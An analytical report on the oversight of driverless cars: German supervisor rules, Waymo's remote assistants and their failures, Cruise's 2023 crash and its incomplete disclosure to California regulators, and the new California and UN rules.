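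Since the ordinance already allows helpers, the present rule is less of a bottleneck than it may sound. But an owner who replaces the supervisor has to notify the authority at once and submit the new person's papers, which is inconvenient if the supervisor falls ill. If a company were the supervisor, it could become unclear which employee was responsible, as in the hiring case that Gaube and colleagues describe. The law could allow a company to be the supervisor but require it to record which employee looked at the pictures and released each manoeuvre, which would meet most of Bitkom's concern.

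Bitkom also objects to the words "at any time". Mobile connections drop briefly when a vehicle moves from one network to another, and a strict authority might withdraw the car's approval because the supervisor can't deactivate it during those gaps. Bitkom wants the law to treat the condition as met if the connection performs continuously and has suitable backups. I agree that a gap of a second hardly matters when nobody is supposed to be watching constantly. But the proposal doesn't say how long a gap may last, and an authority could check a limit in seconds more easily.

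Some of Bitkom's other proposals would move decisions from the state to the manufacturer. It says inspecting the cars every 90 days is unnecessary because they continuously diagnose themselves, and it would let manufacturers set the intervals in their manuals. Self-diagnosis can find a failing sensor, but an inspection ought to test the self-diagnosis too.

Bitkom also wants the KBA to warn a manufacturer that it may revoke a permit before suspending it, because a suspension can do irreparable economic damage. At present the KBA may suspend a permit while it investigates a well-founded suspicion. A warning would give the manufacturer time to respond, but the cars could keep driving in the meantime.

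Bitkom considers the owner's duties practically impossible for private individuals, and it has a strong case. A family with one car can hardly appoint an engineer and arrange a formal inspection every morning. The government knew this in 2021, when it estimated the cost to citizens at zero because it assumed that none of them would own such a car in the foreseeable future. The duty to supervise was written for fleets and would not work for families without changes.

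The research service collected studies and industry positions but made no proposals. The largest obstacle in the sources it reviewed was the lack of internationally harmonised rules, not supervision. Without such rules, manufacturers can't sell the same car in enough countries. The service also reports a 2024 study by the Fraunhofer institute IAO in which companies considered the qualifications for technical supervisors too high.

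The government introduced another bill to amend the Road Traffic Act in early 2026. According to the research service, the bill replaces the Act's terms for Level 3 driving with a single term, "automated driving". An Act of 12 May 2026 amended the AFGBV. The amended ordinance still requires the supervisor to be a natural person with the same qualifications, and it keeps the daily test drive and the inspection every 90 days, so Bitkom's main requests on these points remain unmet.

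### Can an owner supervise software that only the manufacturer understands?

The transport company in the example did not write its shuttles' software and probably has nobody who could read it, so making the company supervise the software may seem odd.

In Germany, the supervisor doesn't need to understand the car's program. The car has to detect when it reaches its limits, report its faults and propose manoeuvres, and the supervisor has to judge a street scene, which any experienced driver can do. The manufacturer must give the owner its safety documents and a manual that enables the supervisor to respond correctly to faults, and must train her. The KBA has to approve changes to the car before anyone uses them, so the manufacturer can't raise the threshold for an alert without approval. The association of German transport companies complains that this rule is burdensome and wants to exempt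 updates that only improve comfort.

Relying on a technical supervisor works well when a delivery van blocks the shuttle, because the shuttle detects that it is stuck and alerts her. It works poorly when the shuttle misreads a speed sign, because the shuttle then sends no alert. She has the authority to deactivate the shuttle, but she isn't watching it and has no duty to. Because her monitoring depends on the system she monitors, an onboard checker with its own source of information could catch mistakes that she would never hear about.

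The supervisor must also establish whether a stop was necessary, which may be difficult. If the shuttle stopped for a plastic bag, the pictures will probably show it, but if two sensors briefly gave conflicting readings, she has to rely on the explanation the manufacturer's system gives her. The KBA can demand access to the manufacturer's software and algorithms, but the ordinance doesn't give the owner that right.

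Experience with many vehicles would help here. Suppose a software fault stops one shuttle in ten each month. A company with ten shuttles sees the fault about once a month and may dismiss it as bad luck. Across 1,000 identical shuttles, it happens more than three times a day. The ordinance requires each supervisor to record what she found but not to send it to the manufacturer. The owner and the manufacturer can agree to share these records, though each may hesitate if an insurer could later use them to decide whom to sue.

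## Waymo's remote assistants, who advise but do not drive

Waymo has a large fleet of driverless cars, and its remote assistants advise a car while its software drives. They do much the same job as a technical supervisor in Germany, which has detailed rules for supervising driverless cars but no fleet in regular service. Waymo decides when a car contacts an assistant, sets the limits of what assistants may do and keeps the records. No US federal standard governs this work, and the UN rules of 2026 do not cover it either.

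### How a car asks for help

Waymo described its remote assistants' job in a letter of 17 February 2026 to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating remote assistance and whose office published the letter with other companies' replies (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently go on alone. Waymo's system passes the request to an available assistant certified for that kind of request. In simple cases, the assistant says whether anyone is still in the car or whether it is clean. In harder cases, the assistant suggests a path round an obstacle.

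The assistant may receive camera feeds, maps and sensor data, according to Colorado Politics' *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC* (2026). After answering, the assistant returns to a pool and waits for the next car, so nobody follows one car through its whole trip.

While a Waymo car waits for an assistant's answer, it keeps making its own decisions, and it usually resolves the question before the answer arrives. The scene may also change during the wait (Waymo, 2024). In one of the company's videos, an assistant suggests a route, but the car holds back because a cyclist is about to ride into its path. Waymo says its cars can reject any suggestion, and that it checks this part of the system in every software release.

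In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 cars and about 70 assistants on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. About half of the assistants worked in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in two cities in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. A full answer takes longer because the assistant has to look and think. Waymo says only that the average is "a matter of seconds".

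The fleet has grown since then. In November, Waymo recalled about 4,500 robotaxis because some had entered closed freeway lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). With the same 70 assistants, Waymo would have one for about every 64 cars. But it may have hired more, and it says its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves.

### Why the assistants may not steer

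Waymo says it has never used remote driving, because delay matters far more to a remote driver than to an adviser. A remote driver in the Philippines would see a pedestrian step out a quarter of a second after it happened, and the command to brake would take another quarter of a second to reach the car.

A remote driver also needs a connection that never fails, but Waymo's cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a place to pull over. And an assistant who joins in the middle of a scene has little context. The car may have been tracking a cyclist for half a minute before the assistant first sees the street, so it makes sense to let the car decide when to move.

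Waymo gives some assistants stronger powers. Its Event Response Team, which works only in the United States, deals with collisions, the police and towing. The NTSB reported that a robotaxi struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the same report.

The team also has a tool for a car stuck in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. A team member can prompt the car to creep forward at two miles an hour, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. At that speed the car moves less than a foot in the 0.3 seconds a signal takes to reach an American centre and return. German law likewise limits a supervisor outside the vehicle to moving it at walking pace. Waymo told Markey that nobody had used the tool outside training.

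Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, gives its assistants more authority. In its March 2026 letter to Markey, Tesla said that they help only when the car or a passenger asks, and that they can change the car's path or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. As a last resort they can also drive it. They may take control only when the car is moving at two miles an hour or less, and may then drive at up to ten. Tesla says this lets them quickly move a car out of a bad position instead of leaving it there until an employee or a firefighter arrives. All of Tesla's assistants are its own employees in Austin and Palo Alto. Tesla did not disclose its delay, which matters more for a company that permits remote driving, because a car moving at ten miles an hour covers more than four feet in 0.3 seconds.

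### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut off as many as 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

The cars' rule for dark traffic lights was to treat the junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asked an assistant to confirm that it could go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and that the requests for confirmation came in a spike. The assistants fell behind, and some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

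Requests can quickly outpace the assistants. Suppose 70 assistants spend 30 seconds on each request, so they can answer 140 a minute, and they receive 100 a minute on an ordinary evening. Then the traffic lights fail in part of the city, where 500 cars each reach a dark junction every two minutes and ask for confirmation at one junction in four. This adds about 62 requests a minute. The assistants now fall behind by about 22 a minute, and after ten minutes around 225 requests are waiting. A car that asks then will wait more than a minute and a half for an answer, holding up the drivers behind it.

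Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear such a jam, somebody may have to move one particular car first, which is difficult if each assistant handles one car at a time in queue order.

It is unclear how much of the congestion Waymo caused. The company blamed the city's gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights, and police officers were directing traffic. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that most passengers had finished their trips before the cars pulled over or returned to their depots. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

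Three days after the power cut, Waymo promised to update the software across its fleet so that its cars would handle such failures better, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). In the example, the backlog disappears if the cars ask for help at one dark junction in ten instead of one in four. Twelve more assistants would also prevent it, though Waymo would have to train them and keep them on duty on ordinary evenings too. But a power cut that affected twice as many cars would overwhelm the assistants again after either change, so a company also needs a way to take cars off the road as the queue grows. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and makes fewer cars available if necessary.

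Requesting confirmation less often also has a drawback, because remote assistants get fewer chances to catch the car's mistakes.

Events other than power cuts can also make many cars request help at once. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Colorado Politics that she expects severe traffic jams if Waymo starts a service in Washington, where motorcades, protests and road closures are common. Waymo replied that it had tested its cars there for almost two years, over more than 300,000 miles, with a trained person behind the wheel. Those tests may show how a car responds to a motorcade, but they involved too few cars to show what happens when hundreds meet road closures in the same ten minutes.

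### A wrong answer about a school bus

In the power cut, the assistants' answers came too late. In Austin, Texas, an answer came in time but was wrong.

Texan drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children. In September 2025, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta, and the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after it learned of this from the media. Waymo updated its software by mid-November and filed a recall of 3,067 cars in December. (In a software recall, the company sends the cars an update, and nobody has to take them to a garage.)

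Violations continued after the update. By late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The district, an outside monitor, used cameras on its buses to catch mistakes that neither the cars nor Waymo's assistants had prevented. But it could only record and report them. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused the district's request to stop running during school bus hours.

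The NTSB opened its own investigation. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. A bus had stopped to pick up pupils, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi answered "No", and the car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, without a crash.

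The NTSB has established that the wrong answer came just before the car moved, but has not yet determined the probable cause. It expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, until early 2027. The preliminary report does not explain why the assistant answered "No" or establish whether the car would have stayed where it was without an answer. But the question would seem to have no purpose if the answer had no effect.

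The car was supposed to be able to reject bad advice, but it could do so only if it had other evidence that the advice was bad. If an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors detect the cyclist and the car can reject the path. Beside a school bus, the road may be empty, and the bus's lights and stop arms are then the only reason to stay put. The car had just requested help with those signals, presumably because its system was uncertain about them. An assistant's advice therefore has the most influence where the car is least able to check it. Although the assistant was officially only advising, the answer worked much like permission to go.

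Suppose, for illustration, that the car judges it 60 per cent likely that the bus is loading, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the bus is loading is

0.6 × 0.02/(0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.98)

or about 3 per cent. That sounds low, but it may not be low enough. If hitting a child is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the threshold is about 1 per cent, as it was for the onboard checker's hard stop, and the car should stay where it is. (The real ratio is surely much higher.) A second assistant who also answered "No" would bring the probability down to about 0.06 per cent, provided the two make their mistakes independently. They may not, if both are looking at the same blurred picture. And asking two people doubles the number of answers needed, which is the last thing a company wants during a power cut.

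Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement to CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that the cars had hit nobody in these incidents and were better than human drivers around school buses. He noted that human drivers in Austin had passed stopped buses more than 10,000 times a year. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus. But Austin has many more human drivers than robotaxis, so a fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which Peña did not give.

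On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. NHTSA also wants to find the causes of the later incidents. If assistants' answers caused some of them, software that recognises buses better would help prevent such incidents only to the extent that it made the cars send fewer questions or rely less on the answers.

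### What the critics want to know

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote assistants intervene, and none would tell him. His office's report on the investigation, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), argues that the public needs this figure to judge how far the cars drive themselves. Waymo also declined to provide its internal rules for assistants or a list of crashes and near misses in which an assistant played a part. It said competitors could use these to learn how its engineering was progressing.

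Waymo added that the number of requests is not very informative, since the cars resolve most of them without help. This is a fair objection, but it would be more useful to know how many answers were wrong and how many of those the cars rejected. On 12 January a car accepted a wrong answer. The safeguard would look fairly good if Waymo's cars had rejected 99 other wrong answers, and useless if they had accepted all 99. Waymo logs every exchange between an assistant and a car and regularly audits the logs, so it could probably estimate both numbers. It objected to putting confidential data in a letter that might become public, but a regulator could agree to keep the data confidential. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistants.

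Markey also objects to assistants who have no American driving licence. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with assistants abroad, and Peña told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that he didn't know how many it had there. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo's assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though they do not fully control the car, and that their qualifications therefore matter. Waymo replies that its staff in the Philippines hold a local licence, speak good English, have clean driving records, learn the road rules of the places where the cars run and retrain every six months.

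The school bus case gives only limited support to a licence rule, because the assistant who answered "No" was in Michigan. In his report, Markey asks whether that assistant had an American licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. But a delay of a fraction of a second can hardly explain a mistake about a stationary bus with its stop arms out. Showing assistants recordings of many buses and counting their mistakes would be more useful. Waymo says it already trains and tests assistants with recorded events, but its letter does not give their error rates.

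The assistants' location matters more for security. Cummings worries about people abroad watching live footage of Washington. Waymo answers that a car can refuse any guidance it judges unsafe. That may reassure someone who fears a stranger could take over the car, but it doesn't affect who watches the video.

Waymo has let at least one outside company audit the programme. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, spent several days at one of the assistance centres and confirmed that Waymo followed an industry consortium's guidelines. The audit took place before the mistake in Austin, and following the guidelines doesn't guarantee that the assistants' answers are right.

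Waymo judges its assistants on both correctness and handling time. Both matter because a slow answer can leave a car blocking a junction, and a wrong one can send it past a school bus. But the two aims conflict, since an assistant who looks at each picture for ten seconds instead of five will probably make fewer mistakes and can help only about half as many cars.

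## California's regulator and the suspension of Cruise

Waymo's robotaxis run in California under permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can take them away. In October 2023 the DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

### A manoeuvre meant to reduce risk

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, near Fifth and Market Streets, a car with a human driver struck a woman in a crosswalk, and she fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles an hour, and stopped again with her still underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

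When the DMV suspended Cruise, it objected to the car moving again after the first impact, not to the impact itself. The second movement increased the risk of further injury and may have caused some. Fortune (2024) reported that the car had detected the woman and stopped, but then misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over.

Cruise's car did roughly what a regulator would want after a real side impact. Pulling over is often sensible then, because a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks ambulances and the next driver may run into it. California's rules encourage pulling over by requiring manufacturers to describe how their cars come to a safe stop after a failure, including, where practicable, by moving a safe distance from the traffic lanes.

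The fallback, pulling over, did harm because the car chose it based on a wrong account of what had just happened. A checker that relied on the same account would probably have approved it too. Uber's software made a related mistake in Tempe, where it discarded Herzberg's past positions whenever it reclassified her.

A remote assistant could hardly have stopped the car. If it sped up and slowed down steadily, it averaged about 3.5 miles an hour, or 5.1 feet per second, and moved for about four seconds. An assistant who needed five seconds to understand the scene would have been too late.

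The car could instead have stayed still until an assistant had looked. Suppose that waiting a minute in the lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious crash from behind, and that driving off with somebody underneath is certain to do equally serious harm. The car should then move without waiting only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below 1 in 1,000. No reasonable estimate would be that low just after the car had detected a pedestrian and hit something. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software, and said that with the update the car would have stayed still on 2 October.

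### What Cruise showed the regulator

Representatives of the DMV and the California Highway Patrol met Cruise the day after the crash. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention any further movement. The DMV learned from another government agency that the car had moved again to pull over, and asked Cruise for the rest of the footage, which arrived on 13 October.

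Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise's summary of the findings, its staff played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging in meetings with officials, but did not point out the dragging aloud. Connectivity problems may explain part of the disagreement with the DMV. But even if the video played properly, it had nine panes, and officials could easily have missed the dragging if nobody told them to look for it.

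Some Cruise employees already knew about the dragging but had not told the colleagues who briefed the regulators. Those colleagues found out while watching the video with officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise's leaders then focused on making sure journalists knew another car had hit the woman first, and did not correct what they had told the public.

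Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive regulators in the oral briefings of 3 October. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that the firm's clients included Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contained nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. The report was still damaging to Cruise. But its finding about intent covers only that day's briefings, and Cruise also sent regulators written reports.

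### The suspension and the penalties

On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and for driverless testing. It suspended the commercial permit because it found that the cars were not safe for the public, as they might be unable to respond properly when a pedestrian was involved in a crash. It also found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information and that the company's omission had hindered its evaluation of the cars. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. To get the commercial permit back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies.

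Cruise learned of the decision at 10:30 that morning and said it would stop all driverless operations in San Francisco, KQED reported. Two days later it stopped them in other states too. Its leaders and about a quarter of its workforce lost their jobs, and the Justice Department opened an investigation, according to Fortune (2024).

The federal penalties came later and were small for a subsidiary of General Motors. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its early crash reports. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deal that deferred prosecution.

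In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service, so the crash was not the only reason. But Cruise had spent most of the previous year trying to return to the road while Waymo expanded.

### A monitor that depended on the company

The DMV could withdraw Cruise's cars from service, the strongest form of intervention, but it had little information of its own. It had no camera at the junction and no direct access to the car's records, so it depended on Cruise, whose permit was at risk, for its first account of the crash.

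Cruise had to inform several agencies and briefed them separately, so they could compare what each had seen and heard. The DMV discovered the omission by talking to another agency, but this was partly luck, and Cruise kept running driverless cars for 22 days after the crash. The DMV had the full video for the last 11 of those days. If the cars were unsafe on 24 October, they had been just as unsafe on the 13th, though the DMV may have needed the time to study the evidence.

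Suspending a whole fleet is also drastic when the evidence is uncertain. The onboard checker's threshold, C/(C + B), applies to a regulator too. Suppose that suspending a dangerous fleet averts harm of 100 (B), and that suspending a safe one does harm of 25 (C), because passengers lose the service and employees their work. The department should suspend the fleet only if it thinks the fleet is more than 20 per cent likely to be dangerous. Putting a human driver back in every car might avert harm of 80 if the fleet is dangerous and do harm of 5 if it is safe, which gives a threshold of about 6 per cent. If the department thinks danger is 10 per cent likely, it should order drivers back into the cars, but if it can only suspend the fleet, it should do nothing.

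In practice the DMV had some options between these choices. In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, the department asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The request presumably carried weight because the department could suspend the permit, but it still depended on the company's consent.

### Notices from the police and orders from firefighters

California has since added smaller powers. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 statute, created some of them, and the DMV's regulations of 28 April 2026 set out the details. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, the emergency rules and the police notices of noncompliance both took effect on 1 July 2026.

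Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, described the notices as a new way for police to cite companies. But the regulation sets no fine for a notice, so a notice works more like a report than a ticket. It is useful mainly because it starts with what an officer saw rather than what a company chose to mention. The DMV can then demand video, sensor data and the driving software's commands.

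A notice would probably have done little about the Cruise crash, because an officer arriving afterwards would have seen only a woman under a stationary car. Notices suit offences that an officer can see happen, such as running a red light or passing a stopped school bus.

Emergency officials received stronger authority. A dispatcher, firefighter or police officer can close an area to a company's cars by sending the company a message that identifies the place by an address, a junction or coordinates. The official needs no approval from the DMV or the company, and decides how long the closure lasts. A mistaken order does little harm, since most cars will take another street.

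The company has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave, but the cars may take longer to do so. For example, a robotaxi near a burning building may be boxed in behind a fire engine and unable to leave even if the company sends the instruction on time. A firefighter can then call on the car's voice link or a dedicated telephone line, and somebody who understands the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. Remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the firefighter directs, or let the firefighter move it.

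The 30-second rule gives a company a reason to keep extra staff available for events like San Francisco's power cut, but the staff who answer firefighters may be the same ones the cars are waiting for. These emergency duties cover only vehicles rated below 10,001 pounds, so they exclude the heavy driverless lorries that California allowed on its roads in the same regulations.

There is little public evidence yet of how officials have used either power.

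### More information, and restrictions short of suspension

The 2026 regulations also require manufacturers to send the DMV the full federal report of every crash in the state. If the federal government abolishes its reporting order, the June 2025 version will continue to apply in California. The rule does not protect the state against incomplete reports. If it had existed in 2023, Cruise could still have sent the DMV the same early reports that left out the dragging.

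California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.8 also lets the department ask a company about an incident after a credible report from a city, a member of the public or a publicly accessible platform. The department can require the company to identify every incident of the same kind, so if a parent posts a video of a robotaxi passing a school bus, it can ask for all the other times the company's robotaxis did this. A company that fails to respond risks losing its permit, and one that misrepresents safety information can lose it immediately.

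The Cruise crash exposes a gap in the rule on data recorders. The rule covers the 30 seconds before a collision, but the car pulled over after it had hit the woman. If that impact counts as the only collision, the rule doesn't clearly require the recorder to keep data from the pull-over, which mattered most. The department can ask for other footage if the company has kept it. Requiring the recorder to preserve the minute after a collision as well would close the gap cheaply.

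Companies must now report quarterly how far each car in their commercial fleets has driven itself, in addition to reporting immobilised cars. Mileage can be used to compare rates between companies of different sizes, but not to calculate how often cars that encounter a stopped school bus pass it. The first quarterly reports were due on 30 September 2026, too recently to show much.

California also regulates remote staff more closely than federal law does. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for Article 3.7 lets a company assign a request only to an assistant it has trained and certified for that kind of request. Assistants must be able to stop a car in its lane and keep it there. The company must explain to the DMV how it decides how many assistants it needs, but the rules do not cap the number of cars per assistant. Each assistant must have a valid driving licence, and the company records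 where it was issued. The rule does not require an American licence, so it would not settle Markey's complaint about Waymo's staff in the Philippines.

The department can now impose restrictions short of suspension, such as shorter hours of operation and a test driver or support person in each car. It can impose them at once if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood that someone may suffer a severe injury, or that a severe injury may get worse, before the department can finish investigating. The part about an injury getting worse closely matches the Cruise crash.

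With these powers, the DMV could have ordered drivers back into Cruise's cars on 13 October 2023 and decided about the permit later. That might not have satisfied the DMV, because drivers couldn't make Cruise tell the truth, even if they could stop a car from dragging someone.

### The companies' objections

The California DMV changed the regulations considerably while consulting on them between April 2025 and February 2026. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* records the objections the department accepted.

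Companies opposed wider reporting of disengagements, the occasions when a self-driving car leaves autonomous mode. They argued that the count included routine and precautionary cases that reveal little about safety. The department agreed and dropped the reports. For cars in testing, it now asks companies about takeovers that follow a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably.

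The old count mixed trivial events with serious ones, and it could penalize a cautious company whose test drivers took over early. But a car can drive dangerously even when every component is working. If a test driver grabs the wheel because the software has misread a speed sign, the company might argue that there was no malfunction and so nothing to report. The department can still ask about a particular incident, but only if it has heard of it.

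The department had also proposed individual permits for remote assistants. Companies replied that assistants do not drive, and the department agreed, adding that permits would be a burden because assistants change jobs often. Remote drivers still need permits. Treating the two roles differently is reasonable for most requests, though less so for the question about the school bus in Austin. But a permit would have checked that assistant's driving record, which has little to do with recognising a bus in a picture. Certifying assistants for each kind of request addresses the problem more directly, as long as the company's tests are hard enough.

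Another proposal would have required companies to submit changes to the safety case within ten business days of a material modification. Companies said it was unclear what counted as material, and the department withdrew the requirement. The department now receives a description of the safety case with an application or when it asks for one. A company needs approval to drive on new types of road or to raise its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, but the list of changes that need approval does not mention ordinary software updates. Germany's KBA, by contrast, must approve changes to a car before anyone uses them. California's approach lets a company repair a dangerous fault overnight, but the company could also introduce a fault in an update that no regulator had approved.

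Makers of purpose-built robotaxis, which may have no steering wheel, objected that they could not let a firefighter move the car by hand. The final rule applies only to cars with an override system. For other cars, the firefighter has to ask the remote staff. In response to concerns about trade secrets, the department said that the outside experts who review safety cases have contracts that require them to keep the cases confidential.

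Some companies were content with these changes. In Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*, Daniel Goff, an industry executive, said the rules let innovation proceed while "ensuring strong state oversight is in place".

### The cities' complaint

San Francisco had less success with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services and shares authority over robotaxis with the DMV. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked the commission to make robotaxis meet safety requirements before letting them expand. In August 2023 the commission authorised Cruise and Waymo to run driverless services across the city. On the day of the suspension, City Attorney David Chiu again called on the commission to reverse the expansion.

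The commission pursued its own case over the crash. An administrative law judge directed Cruise to attach the Quinn Emanuel report to its proposed settlement, as Cruise (2024) noted in a filing. The report gave the commission a much fuller account than officials had received on 3 October, though it came nearly four months after the crash.

The state has met only some of the cities' demands. Local officials can close an area in an emergency, which the law defines as a sudden, unexpected event that requires immediate action. A city can also report an incident to the DMV, which may then demand an explanation from the company. A company that wants to start a service must notify the local authorities of the roads, the starting date and the hours, but it does not need their consent.

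There is a good argument for keeping permits with the state. A robotaxi can cross several cities on one trip. If each city had its own rules about speed, hours and software, a company might be unable to comply with all of them. Few cities could afford the engineers to review a safety case. However, a city's fire department is often the first to know that a robotaxi has blocked an engine, and has to deal with the consequences.

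The emergency power also does not cover problems that recur every day. If a Californian school district asked a company to keep its cars away during school bus hours, as Austin's did, an emergency closure would be hard to justify because the buses come at the same time every morning. The district would have to persuade the DMV to restrict the company's permit.

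## The UN rules of 2026 and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

California and Germany wrote their rules for driverless cars separately, so a manufacturer that wants to use the same car in both places has to satisfy both sets of rules. On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted common rules, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Under these rules, the manufacturer designs and runs the monitoring of its own cars, while a public authority audits the manufacturer and receives its reports. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also relies heavily on the manufacturer but gives the state more ways to find out what the manufacturer has not reported.

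### How a country comes to be bound

The forum adopted two instruments because two treaties cover vehicle rules. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members accept each other's type approvals. A type approval is an authority's decision that a vehicle model meets the rules, and the manufacturer needs it before selling the model. If Germany's KBA approves a driverless bus under Regulation 185, another country that applies the regulation accepts the approval without retesting the bus, though national law still determines where the bus may run.

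Regulation 185 can't take effect before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. According to a notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to the treaty's members on 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. A country won't be bound on the starting date if it objects or says it doesn't intend to apply the regulation from then. According to the European Commission (2025), the European Union builds such regulations into its own approval law, either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules.

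Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has much the same content but belongs to a 1998 treaty, which the United States has joined. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that after a vote in the forum, each member is expected to begin bringing all or part of the regulation into its national rules, and to give the forum written reasons if it finds that it cannot. An American carmaker therefore has no new duty until an American authority makes a rule.

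American manufacturers certify their own cars, and no federal authority approves a model before it goes on sale. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and technology companies, supports the global regulation but wants any American version to keep self-certification. A management system that an authority audits in Germany might then have no outside auditor in the United States.

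### What the manufacturer has to build

The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning the people and procedures it uses to look for hazards, decide what to do about them and record its reasons. UN News reports that auditors must check this system and that it must cover the whole life of the driving software. Uber's self-driving unit would have struggled to pass a serious audit in 2018, when it had no safety department and rarely watched its videos of operators.

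The manufacturer must also submit a safety case that uses evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads to show that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The January draft required the car to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance score that a car must reach. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that they rely more on the management system, the safety case and reports from the road than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a session report on the *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) page of GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of documents on vehicle rules.

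There is a good reason not to set pass marks. Nobody can write a test for every street, and a car can pass a test in which a dummy crosses the road at noon and still brake late for a real person at dusk. But without pass marks, the authority has to judge the manufacturer's argument using evidence the manufacturer selected. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers, also complains about the vagueness, because a company that certifies its own cars needs to know what counts as passing. It also objects to the requirement that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions", which it considers unachievable when sensors can be obscured and other people drive unpredictably. It would prefer to ask whether the risk was unreasonable.

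The draft requires a car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. If the Cruise car had followed this rule, it would not have dragged the woman in San Francisco, even if its software had misclassified the impact. The Alliance points out that in many parts of the United States such an agent may take some time to arrive. A remote employee who could look at the scene might solve this problem, but the first version of the rules has no requirements for remote assistance.

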